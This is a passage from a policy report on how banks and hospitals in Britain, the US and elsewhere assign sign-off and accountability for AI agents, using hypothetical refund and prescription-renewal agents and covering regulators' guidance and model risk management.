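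Lawyers disagree about how much it helps. Latham & Watkins treats it as usable and advises firms to map each use of AI against the examples, keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations, and prepare for closer scrutiny. David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, thinks it does little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

Rundle's complaint is reasonable when applied to what MPs on the Treasury Committee asked for, which was the level of assurance expected of senior managers. Examples let a firm compare itself with others, but they are a poor way to set a minimum because they only show that it lies somewhere between the good ones and the bad ones. If the FCA praised a bank that reworks a sample of its agent's decisions every week, a manager whose team does so every month couldn't tell whether monthly checks are unreasonable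 or just less good.

Earlier FCA findings on AI were similarly general. In September the regulator reported on firms that use the most advanced models in cyber security, where fast automated action is especially tempting. It told them to consider whether they had clear ownership, "appropriate guardrails", access to information about their systems and specialist review, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The firms said that human oversight remained critical. This is all sensible, but a manager could agree with it and still not know whether to let an agent isolate an infected server without human approval.

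The FCA updated the October publication on 1 December. Its promise not to act covers material that was current at the time, so a manager who relies on an example should keep a dated copy with the mandate.

### The FCA's page on agents

On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page specifically about agents. It is partly for technology providers and social media platforms, and much of it covers consumer products and when they need authorisation. Less of it covers an agent that works inside a bank's complaints department. One part does apply directly to senior managers, and Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) describes it.

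A firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how autonomous a system is, what risks it creates, and what controls those risks require, both in real time and under stress.

Before the refund mandate is signed, it is worth asking the head of customer service about the agent's autonomy and the risks it poses. Can the agent reopen a complaint that a clerk has closed, or split one refund into two? Which customers would lose most from a mistake, and would they notice?

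The mention of stress is especially useful. Suppose a software fault charges 200,000 customers a £40 fee overnight. The £2 million monthly limit suggested earlier would cover only 50,000 refunds, and the agent could reach it within a day. If the payment system then blocks further refunds, the bank needs staff to take over the queue. If a worried executive instead raises the limit to £10 million over the phone, the agent will handle far more money than planned, while the complaints are very different from those in its tests. The bank should decide beforehand who may raise the limit and on what evidence.

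By Albu's account, the page doesn't specify how much testing is enough, who should sign, or whether one approval can cover many actions. It doesn't require approval for each action either, so a senior manager can approve a class of actions but has no assurance from the FCA that doing so was reasonable. The FCA plans regular updates to the page and an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers, which may fill some of these gaps. Until then, a cautious manager could start with a smaller class, such as refunds of up to £50, and use the results as evidence for approving a larger one.

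### Accountability regimes elsewhere

Several other countries also have rules for naming responsible individuals in advance, but a bank that wants to use its refund agent abroad would find that the rules differ from country to country.

| Place | Regime | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Senior Executive Accountability Regime, from July 2024 | Statute and regulations |
| Australia | Financial Accountability Regime, for banks from March 2024 | Statute |
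| Hong Kong | Managers-in-charge, from 2017 | Regulator's circular, resting on existing law |
| Singapore | Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct, from September 2021 | Guidelines that are not legally binding |

Ireland's regime is the closest to the British one. Its senior executives also have statements of responsibilities and a similar duty to take reasonable steps, but the wording on delegation differs. British managers must find an appropriate person when they delegate their "responsibilities", which leaves room to argue that issuing refunds is only a task and so falls outside the rule. That argument is weaker in Ireland, where the conduct standards refer to delegated tasks and require managers to assign them to an appropriate person with effective oversight. An Irish manager could reply that a human deputy has the task and uses the agent to carry it out, but the mandate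 would then need to name that deputy.

Australia's statute gives more detail about reasonable steps, which include appropriate governance and risk management, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and procedures for finding and fixing problems. Banks must also make a senior executive responsible for handling customer disputes, and that executive would clearly be responsible for the refund agent. A mandate with clear limits would be decent evidence of governance and of safeguards on delegation, but the bank would need its complaints data to show that it can find problems. Regulators can disqualify an executive who fails in these duties, and the bank must cut that person's deferred bonus. Executives do not face fines for their own failures in these duties, so the Australian regime, as written, is somewhat more lenient than the British one.

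The Australian Securities and Investments Commission reviewed 23 financial firms in 2024 and found that nearly half had no policies that considered fairness or bias towards consumers when using AI. The review mostly predates agents, but it suggests that an accountability law doesn't by itself make firms write such policies.

A class-level mandate for refunds looks most doubtful in Hong Kong, because of a circular on generative AI and consumers that the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises banks, issued in August 2024. The circular holds boards and senior management accountable for all decisions that generative AI drives. It also expects banks, during the early stage of any customer-facing application, to keep a human in the loop who retains control of the decision. Hong Kong's managers-in-charge regime, which has securities firms name the people in charge of eight core functions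 such as risk management and information technology, would not cover a retail bank's fee refunds.

The refund agent writes to customers and decides what they get, so it probably could not start work there under a class-level mandate. The bank would have to begin with clerks approving each refund and move to a mandate later. The circular does not specify how long the early stage lasts. Hong Kong's securities regulator took a similar position that November on investment advice and research, asking firms to have a person check a language model's output for accuracy before it reaches the client.

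Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines on individual accountability, firms should identify the senior managers responsible for core functions and hold them responsible for the conduct of business under their charge. A manager who departs from the guidelines does not commit an offence, but the authority considers a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risk. In November 2025 the authority proposed further guidelines on AI risk management, which would explicitly cover AI agents. Firms would list their AI uses, rate each by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, and apply stronger controls to those with higher ratings. The proposal includes a 12-month transition period after the authority issues the guidelines, and the final text may differ.

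The Singaporean proposal comes closer than the British material to distinguishing people who approve an agent's actions from people who only observe them. Removing the clerk who approves each refund makes the bank more reliant on the agent, which would tend to raise the agent's risk rating. The bank could still sign a mandate, but signing one would itself be a reason for more testing and monitoring.

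### No American equivalent

The United States has no general regime of this kind. Federal banking regulators can fine executives or ban them from the industry for breaking the law or for unsafe practices, and the fines can be far larger than in Britain. In January 2020 John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million penalty over the bank's sales practices. But banks do not have to file a document in advance setting out each executive's responsibilities. An American bank can therefore leave it unclear which executive is responsible for an AI agent until something goes wrong, and then has to work out who was.

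Brokerage is the main exception. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokerage firms, requires each firm to designate a registered principal (a qualified supervisor) for each type of business and to keep written supervisory procedures. FINRA considers these rules technology-neutral and reminded firms in June 2024 that the rules apply to generative AI.

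FINRA's supervision rule is a useful precedent for anyone defending class-level approval. A registered principal must review all of the firm's securities transactions and record the review in writing, but FINRA allows a risk-based system in which the principal concentrates on the riskiest transactions and need not examine every one in detail. FINRA therefore accepts that one person can properly supervise a large class of transactions without studying each one. The rule concerns review rather than authority to act, so it doesn't license an agent to trade.

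FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, addresses AI agents. Its concerns include agents that act without human validation and approval, agents that exceed the authority their users intended, and chains of steps that are hard to trace afterwards. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor what an agent can access, how to record what it does, how to restrict its behaviour, and where to keep a human in the loop. The last suggestion implies that not every step needs a human, although FINRA does not say so. The report creates no new legal requirements.

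At a brokerage firm, it makes sense for the designated principal to sign a mandate and for the firm to keep it in its written procedures. FINRA's rules don't cover the refund agent at an ordinary bank.

### What supervisors ask in private

International bodies are not about to harmonise this guidance. The Financial Stability Board, through which the major economies coordinate financial regulation, began consulting in June 2026 on sound practices for firms that adopt AI. Mills counts the consultation among the early resources from international bodies, and observes that these bodies are not yet seeking to set comprehensive standards. The board has no legal power over banks, and its members decide what to do with its work, so the sound practices would reach senior managers through national regulators, if at all.

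Supervisors can move faster than their published guidance by asking banks questions directly. In October, Reuters reported that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology or used agents in cyber defence, and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

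The report relies on six unnamed people and doesn't describe what answers the supervisors would accept. The supervisors' questions seem to come mainly from fear of cyberattacks and market disruption, which an agent issuing a £40 refund is unlikely to cause. But a question about control is still awkward for any bank whose agents run on software permissions that nobody in the business has signed off on.

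With a class-level mandate, such a bank could give a better answer. Its head of customer service could produce the agent's limits, the test results behind them, and the date someone last checked that the agent stops when told to. No British authority has said this would be enough, and the Hong Kong circular suggests it would not be for a new customer-facing agent. A manager in London who signs today relies on their own judgement of what is reasonable, and should write down their reasons promptly.

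## Who answers for an AI system in a hospital

Healthcare has no close equivalent of the bank's senior manager. If the hypothetical renewal agent sends a patient tablets they should have stopped taking, regulators and courts might hold the hospital, a doctor, a pharmacist or the software supplier responsible, under different rules for each. No general rule in England or the United States requires a hospital to name in advance one person who answers for everything the agent does.

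### The provider and its directors in England

The main duties belong to the organisation. A hospital trust or company must register with the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects English health and care services. As the "registered provider", it must provide safe care under regulations from 2014. If a breach causes avoidable harm, the CQC can prosecute the provider, which has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence. The banking rules put this burden of proof on the regulator.

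Each provider also appoints a nominated individual, a director, manager or secretary who supervises the management of its services. The role is somewhat like a senior manager's, but it is broader, since it may cover everything a trust does, and the regulations set no personal penalty for supervising badly. At a large trust, the nominated individual, perhaps the chief nurse, may not know that the renewal agent exists.

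Directors have to pass a fit-and-proper test. The provider must make sure that they are of good character, have the competence and experience for the job, and have had no part in serious misconduct or mismanagement in providing care. The test does not require them to have asked who controls the hospital's AI. The CQC checks whether the provider has applied the test properly.

In July 2025 the government announced that it would legislate to let the Health and Care Professions Council, which regulates paramedics and physiotherapists among others, bar senior NHS leaders for serious misconduct. The announcement itself barred no one, because the ban needed new legislation. The ban also addresses a different kind of failure from Carlos Abarca's at TSB. If a hospital director relied on a weak assurance, as he did, that might well not count as serious misconduct.

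### What the Clinical Safety Officer signs

The Clinical Safety Officer comes closest to personally signing off on a particular system. Two NHS standards call for this role, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the hospitals and other organisations that use them, so the renewal agent should have one safety officer at the supplier and another at the hospital. According to Medilink's *So… Why Do I Need a Clinical Safety Officer?*, the manufacturer's officer must be a registered healthcare professional with relevant clinical experience and training in clinical risk management.

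Each officer approves a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. To build it, a team lists the hazards, meaning the ways the system could contribute to harming a patient. The team estimates how severe and how likely each hazard is, adds controls, and estimates the risk that remains. It records all this in a hazard log, which the safety case report summarises.

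One hazard is that the renewal agent renews a medicine when the patient's blood test is overdue. Suppose the agent handles 3,000 renewals a month and its check misses an overdue test once in every 10,000 renewals. The hospital should expect about one such error every three months. By signing, the hospital's safety officer accepts that risk as tolerable with the controls in place. The signature doesn't cover data protection or value for money, or give the agent legal authority to prescribe.

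The approval has no fixed expiry date. The supplier and the hospital must repeat the analysis when they modify the system, and must reassess the safety case when incidents or other evidence from live use undermine it. This works well if somebody notices the change, but gradual drift may go unnoticed, and so may a pharmacist's addition to the medicines list if nobody tells the safety officer.

NHS England is reviewing both standards, but the 2018 versions are still current. NHS England accepts in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that the standards do not adequately address the new risks of AI. Eleven focus groups in 2025 identified AI governance and complex interactions between systems as critical gaps, and wanted stronger monitoring after launch. The public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review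 of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, and NHS England will publish its response before it revises either standard.

Official sources describe the standards' legal force differently. *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, the NHS advice to adopters from the AI and Digital Regulations Service, calls compliance "legally required". NHS England's more recent account is that health bodies must "have regard to" the standards, a weaker duty that lets them consider a standard and still depart from it for good reason. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with standards of this kind, in force since July 2025, and in February 2026 it allowed that duty to extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use these powers. A hospital that skips the safety case therefore probably takes a smaller legal risk today than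 it would after such a revision.

Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements, some suppliers also need a "Clinical Authority to Release", which NHS England's clinical safety group issues after reviewing the supplier's safety case and other evidence. This authorises the release of a product, but doesn't give a particular hospital permission to let an agent renew prescriptions unsupervised.

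### Boards, medical staff and licences in the United States

American hospitals divide responsibility between the board and the doctors. To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must meet federal conditions of participation, which require a governing body that is legally responsible for the hospital's conduct, including services that contractors provide. The governing body appoints a chief executive to manage the hospital. It also appoints the medical staff, the organised body of doctors and other practitioners, which is accountable to the governing body for the quality of medical care.

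A vendor's contract therefore doesn't relieve the board of responsibility for a renewal agent. But the conditions don't require the board to name an executive for each system, and the heaviest penalty, losing Medicare, falls on the hospital. Hospitals already authorise classes of acts by people. The medical staff recommend which procedures each practitioner may perform, and the practitioner then performs them without asking again. Hospitals grant these "privileges" to people whose training and record they can examine, and there is no equivalent process for software.

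Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that physicians also remain accountable to the state boards that license them, although there is too little case law to predict how disputes over AI agents will end. It gives the example of a clinician who follows an agent's bad advice. Disciplining the clinician would be harder to justify if the agent had acted alone and the clinician had neither seen the case nor agreed to the arrangement.

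The most relevant national guidance came in September 2025 from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and health-system group. Under this voluntary guidance, hospitals should set up formal governance for AI that includes people with the right expertise. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, lists more specific steps, including testing tools on local data, asking vendors for information about bias, training staff for their roles, and reporting safety events confidentially to independent bodies.

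The guidance counts near-misses and declining performance as safety events, according to Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute. This is sensible, but near-misses usually come to light because somebody catches an error in time. If a doctor reviews each renewal and stops a dangerous one, the hospital can report a near-miss. Without that review, the same error may be recorded only after it hurts someone. A hospital that removes the approval step should check a sample of renewals, because otherwise a fall in reported near-misses could look like an improvement.

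### What British authorities said about agents in 2026

The fullest British statement on responsibility came from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an advisory body that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) established in 2025. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September. The government accepted all 44 less than a month later, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance doesn't change the law, and much of the detail is still to come. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA has promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices this month and a consultation next year on how to classify them.

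HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes the commission's preferred model, in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a hospital would set out which risk controls each must provide, partly so that frontline staff do not carry all the responsibility once a product is in use.

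The commission also warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame when AI goes wrong. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims and complaints, welcomed the warning in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. It agreed that professionals should not be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage, but was disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendation on product liability law. Medical Protection has an obvious interest in moving liability away from doctors, but its criticism is fair, since the *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that commissioners considered unclear liability a significant obstacle to adoption.

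Professional regulators look first to the individual professional. The General Pharmaceutical Council says pharmacy professionals remain personally accountable for their decisions and actions when they use AI, according to Pharmacy Business' *Pharmacists should use professional judgement while using AI*. A pharmacist who dispenses a renewal from the agent clearly makes a decision, but it is less clear what they have decided if the agent's renewals look exactly like those a doctor has checked. If the agent's renewals were labelled, the pharmacist would at least know that no doctor had checked them.

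On agents, the commission discussed a paper that proposed tiers of regulation based on a system's autonomy. Commissioners welcomed the tiers but wanted other factors considered too. They also advised that agents should progress somewhat as human professionals do, by showing capability over time before taking on riskier work, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* (2026). The final recommendations include a similar idea for new AI models generally. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares staged authorisations to a learner driver's L-plates, with close supervision until a model has shown that it performs safely in practice.

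For the renewal agent, this might mean that a doctor approves every renewal for three months, after which the agent renews a few low-risk medicines on its own. This fits a class-level mandate and gives the hospital a sensible way to choose the class. But someone at the hospital must decide whether three months of good results are enough, and good results with antihistamines are only weak evidence that the agent can safely renew blood thinners.

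The commission heard from more than 12,000 people and found broad support for AI in healthcare on conditions that included "meaningful human oversight". A pharmacist who checks every renewal would meet that condition, but it is less clear whether a team that checks a monthly sample would. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, warns that "agentic debt" builds up when agents displace the points at which people exercise judgement. Its proposed remedies include limits on what AI can do, so it doesn't necessarily object to mandates. The worry is more that staff who stop making routine decisions may later be unable to tell when the agent makes them badly.

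### An approval that nobody gave

Suppose an English hospital buys the renewal agent in January. The supplier's safety case assumes that a doctor approves each renewal, and the hospital uses it that way. In March the project team proposes to drop the doctor's approval for 40 medicines. By then several people have a role:

| Person or body | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Supplier's safety officer | Whether the product is acceptably safe for its stated use |
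| Hospital's safety officer | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable in this hospital |
| Chief pharmacist | Which medicines are suitable for the list |
| Medical director | What standards doctors must follow |
| Trust board | How the hospital manages risk overall |

The team sends the 40 medicines to the chief pharmacist, who confirms that stable patients can safely receive them without a new appointment. The chief pharmacist assumes that the safety officer has approved removing the doctor. The team then lists "medicines list approved by pharmacy" as a control in the hazard log. The safety officer takes this to mean that the chief pharmacist has authorised the agent to renew those medicines, judges the remaining risk acceptable, and signs.

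Both people answered the question they were asked, and both signatures are on file, but neither person authorised the agent to renew a prescription without a doctor. The medical director might have objected but saw no document that needed a decision. The nominated individual and the board are responsible for how the trust is run, but they would probably learn of this gap only after an incident.

The same misunderstanding can affect a safety check. The chief pharmacist might include a blood pressure medicine, assuming that the agent will hold any renewal with an overdue kidney test. The safety officer might rate a missed test as low risk, assuming that pharmacy has listed only medicines for which a late test does little harm. Each then relies on a precaution the other never took. An American hospital could have the same problem if its pharmacy committee and its AI committee approved the agent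 separately.

The hospital could ask each signatory to write down what they are relying on someone else to have approved. The chief pharmacist would write "safety officer has approved removal of doctor", the safety officer would write "pharmacy has authorised renewal", and anyone who read both would see that each was relying on the other. Adding a third signature would help less, because the third person could also assume that someone else had given the missing approval.

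### Can a safety case serve as a mandate?

A safety case already has much of what a class-level mandate needs. It is in writing, a named clinician approves it, and it covers a stated use for every patient within its scope. Neither standard requires the officer to approve individual cases. One signature can therefore satisfy the hospital's clinical safety process for thousands of renewals, as long as the hospital keeps the analysis up to date.

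Unlike a mandate, the officer's approval covers a judgement about risk and does not give permission to act. Someone can conclude that an unattended renewal is safe enough without having the power to permit it. Even the medical director may lack that power, because the law on prescribing limits what a hospital can delegate to software.

A safety case also doesn't have to limit volume. If the hospital extends the agent from 3,000 renewals a month to 30,000, an error rate of one in 10,000 produces about three errors a month instead of one every three months or so. More patients are likely to be affected, though the estimated risk to each is the same. Unless the safety case sets a cumulative limit, the team could make that change without thinking it needed a new decision.

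A senior clinician who runs the prescribing service should probably sign a mandate separate from the safety case, where the law allows one. The mandate should cite the version of the safety case it relies on and lapse if the safety officer withdraws approval of that version. The hospital could instead add the missing terms to the safety case and ask the safety officer to sign for both purposes. That would avoid a second document, but it would put the officer in the same awkward position as a chief risk officer who signed for the refund agent.

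## Approving a model for a use

A bank's closest equivalent to the hospital's safety case comes from model risk management. As in the hospital, one signature covers thousands of cases as long as the system keeps to a stated use, and people can easily mistake that signature for permission to act.

The template for approving a model for a use is American. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Earlier publications had concentrated on validation, and the Federal Reserve described this one as also covering development, use and governance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin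 2026-13.

The new guidance excludes AI agents, and people disagree about what that implies. Banks built the approval process around models that produce a number, so it is easiest to follow using one of those as an example.

### How an ordinary model gets approved

Suppose a bank develops a tool that estimates how likely a borrower is to default on a personal loan. The bank first has to decide whether the tool counts as a model. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This tool clearly qualifies. A spreadsheet that adds up fees does not, and neither does software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. The 2011 definition was wider because it didn't require complexity and also included methods based on mathematical theories, according to Orrick's *Agencies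 Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The bank then adds the model to its inventory, a register of models in use or under development. An entry would normally list the model's owner, its purpose, the version running and its known weaknesses.

How a bank grades a model determines how much work follows. The agencies distinguish a model's materiality from its inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and number of assumptions. Materiality depends on the model's exposure (how much of the bank's business relies on its output) and its purpose. For example, a model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally ranks higher than one that doesn't. If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor it and watch for signs that it is becoming material.

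Validators next examine the model's design and assumptions, and compare its output with what later happened. For example, if the model gave each of 1,000 past borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 30 should have defaulted; if 60 did, it understates the risk by half. Validators also review how the bank will monitor the model once it is running. What the agencies call "effective challenge" requires validators to have the expertise to find faults, the independence to judge them objectively, and the standing in the bank to get changes made.

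A bank generally validates a model before first using it. If the business need is urgent, the bank may start using the model earlier, but it should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and add controls, such as a cap on how much it uses the model.

The bank uses the validators' findings to decide whether to approve the model for a particular use. For example, it might approve the model for estimating defaults on personal loans of up to £25,000 to existing customers. If someone later wants to use it for mortgages, the bank should analyse the new use and review the controls again, even if the model has not changed.

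After approval, the bank monitors whether the model still performs as expected as its products, customers and markets change. SR 11-7 expected banks to validate material changes to a model before putting them into effect. SR 26-2 is looser and treats the frequency and scope of changes as one factor in when and how a bank validates.

The agencies don't name the signatory at any of these steps. They say only that sound governance identifies the "individual(s) responsible" for key activities. Titles vary between banks, but at a large one the signatures usually fall roughly like this:

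| Step | What the bank decides | Who usually signs |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Whether the tool is a model, and what it is for | The model's owner, a manager in the business that uses it |
| Grading | How important and how risky it is | The owner proposes a grade and the model risk team confirms it |
| Validation | Whether it works well enough for the stated use | The lead validator |
| Approval | Whether the bank may use it, and on what conditions | The head of model risk or a committee |
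| Monitoring | Whether it still works | The owner reports and the model risk team reviews |
| Material change | Whether the earlier approval still holds | The owner declares the change, then validator and approver sign again |

Nobody in the table approves a loan. The model produces a number, and staff follow a separate credit policy to decide what to do with it. The policy might be to accept applicants below 4% and refer the rest to a lending manager. Whoever signs that policy authorises the lending. Banks have therefore for years kept approval of a model separate from authority for the actions based on it, mostly without having to think about it, because the model and the policy were different documents. The refund agent both works out the amount and pays it, so the two approvals are much easier to confuse.

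### What the agencies removed in 2026

The 2011 guidance detailed how to keep validators independent, including their reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Orrick also notes that general principles have replaced detailed duties for boards and senior managers.

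The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. Earlier guidance put the asset figure at $1 billion, according to Orrick.

SR 26-2 is not binding either. Failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although the agencies can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, warns banks against taking much comfort from this. It cites the Government Accountability Office's finding that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act despite being labelled guidance. That argument is weak, because the act governs what agencies must submit to Congress, and its definition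 of a rule includes much non-binding guidance. A better reason for caution is that SR 11-7 was also guidance, and banks still spent heavily on following it.

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The refund agent might well have been excluded anyway, since it produces a payment and a letter, and the guidance defines a model as something that produces a quantitative estimate.

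In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that came with the guidance, the agencies promised to issue, "in the near future," a request for information that would cover banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Nearly eight months later, they do not appear to have issued it.

### Room to experiment, or a duty without instructions

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, sees the exclusion as making room for new technology. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, a speech given shortly after the guidance came out, Bowman (2026) said that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose. She expects other risk-management practices to support the adoption of agents in a way that encourages innovation. On this reading, a bank could try an agent on £20 refunds without first assembling the file it would need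 for a model that calculates capital. Even the sceptical article in *American Banker* accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing thoughtful projects.

Others read the same footnote as leaving banks with a duty but no instructions for meeting it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that the excluded tools remain subject to the general expectations for banks' risk management. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the agencies left these systems out because the technology changes too fast for any fixed framework. It adds that the laws on what a bank does with an AI system's output have not changed.

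The wording supports the second reading on whether a bank needs controls, and the first reading on which controls it needs. A bank may decide that the usual validation file is the wrong way to test a refund agent, but it can't reasonably skip finding out whether the agent works. It has about a dozen pages of principles for a model that estimates defaults, but only one sentence for an agent that pays out money. An examiner who disagrees with the bank's choice of controls could call it an unsafe practice, even though no agency had told the bank beforehand what a safe one looked like. British senior managers have much the same problem with the reasonable steps test.

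### What examiners use in the meantime

Examiners have not waited for the request for information. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use.

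On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it calls "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Its most useful idea is that a bank may grade a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency people have given it and how closely they oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Under SR 26-2, the simple agent's rules might not even count as a model.

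Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the parts that bear on sign-off. Before deployment, and again after a material change, a bank may document:

- what the agent is designed to do, and what it is not
- who or what may set it to work
- which data and systems it may use
- which actions it could take
- when a person must review its work or suspend it

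This would be a decent first draft of a mandate for the refund agent. The bank may also name accountable executives and an owner for each use, and give someone authority to approve the system at important stages of its lifecycle. But the framework doesn't settle whether a person who approves an agent's launch has also authorised the payments it makes.

All of this is optional. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC says it has set no new expectations, and banks are not supposed to assess themselves against the document. Most will probably assess themselves anyway, because it describes what an examiner may ask.

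### Britain and Canada

*SS1/23* (2023), from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, sets out five principles for managing model risk. Unlike SR 26-2, it requires firms to make the most appropriate senior manager responsible for the overall framework. That manager may delegate some of the work but remains accountable for the framework, according to Deloitte's *From principle to practice*. A bank may appoint more than one such manager, and whoever holds the role must attest each year that the bank complies with the principles.

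The framework owner is responsible for ensuring that the bank has a working way to find, grade, test and approve its models. If the refund agent went live and nobody had added it to the inventory, the regulator could fairly ask the framework owner why. That responsibility doesn't make them the right person to authorise refunds, especially when they are the chief risk officer, who has to stay free to challenge the mandate.

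SS1/23 doesn't exclude generative or agentic AI. Its definition of a model also includes qualitative output, so the refund agent isn't exempt just because it writes letters and makes payments. A bank that has to follow SS1/23 would have trouble arguing that the agent isn't a model.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* limits the policy to firms that have permission to calculate their regulatory capital with their own internal models. That was a sensible way to identify banks with large credit and market models, but it is a poor guide to which banks run agents. A young digital bank could automate most of its customer service and still be exempt because it uses the standard formulas for capital.

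Canada's broader standard, Guideline E-23 from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. A Canadian bank that runs the refund agent after that date should expect to list it, rate its risk, review it before deployment and monitor it afterwards. A US bank could take the same steps, but US regulators have not published a standard that calls for them.

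### The same model can advise or act

Suppose the British bank's validators first test the refund agent as an adviser. It proposes the wrong amount in 2% of cases, or 800 a month, and clerks catch half of those errors before paying. Six months later the bank lets the agent pay customers directly. The agent is as accurate as before, and its figures in the validation report are all still correct, but wrong refunds double from 400 a month to 800.

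Model risk management can deal with the clerk's removal if somebody recognises it as a new use. This may be missed because the inventory lists models and so shows no change, and engineers may see the change as connecting one system to another. The bank should record the human role as part of the approved use, so that removing the clerk counts as a material change even if the model stays the same.

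An agent's work is also harder to assess. Borrowers eventually repay or default, so a bank learns how good its estimates were for the people it lent to. But underpaid customers may never complain, so validators need someone to rework the case to find the right answer. They also have to check more than the amount, because the agent could calculate a refund correctly but send it to a closed account, or write to the customer without mentioning the right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

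Grading can go wrong for a similar reason. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and an agent that pays £12 when the bank owes £30 saves the bank £18. On a narrow view of exposure, this error looks like good performance until a regulator orders the bank to compensate everyone. The refunds, at about £1.6 million a month, would also look small beside a large bank's loan book. The agent's purpose is the better argument for a high grade, because regulators have rules on how banks handle complaints.

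### The tools change around the model

A loan default model takes in data and returns a number. The refund agent can read an account, look up a fee, search old complaints, post a credit, send a letter and pass a case to a clerk. With these six tools, it has 7,776 possible five-step sequences. Most are nonsense that no agent would attempt, and validators don't need to test them all. But if an engineer adds a seventh tool that lets the agent reopen closed complaints, the number of sequences more than doubles to 16,807, even though the model itself is unchanged.

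Validators therefore have to test the whole system, including its instructions, its tools and the permissions on its account. They also need to run the same complaint more than once, since an agent may handle it differently each time. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework lets a bank adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how fast a system changes, how much its behaviour varies and how far it depends on models that a provider keeps updating.

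The *American Banker* article on unanswered questions points out that SR 11-7 assumed individual models, each with a named owner and an independent validator, whereas agents may pass work to one another within a single process. For example, one agent might sort the bank's complaints and pass those about fees to the refund agent. A customer who can't repay a loan writes in and mentions a £40 charge, so the sorting agent labels the message a fee complaint. The refund agent pays £40 and closes the case. Each agent may have passed validation separately, and the refund stayed below £250, but the customer needed a different department.

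For ordinary models, SR 26-2 tells banks to consider how models interact as well as the risk of each. For the two complaint agents, that means validating some cases from the customer's first message to the final letter. Somebody also has to own the whole process, and neither agent's owner will necessarily volunteer.

### The provider updates it

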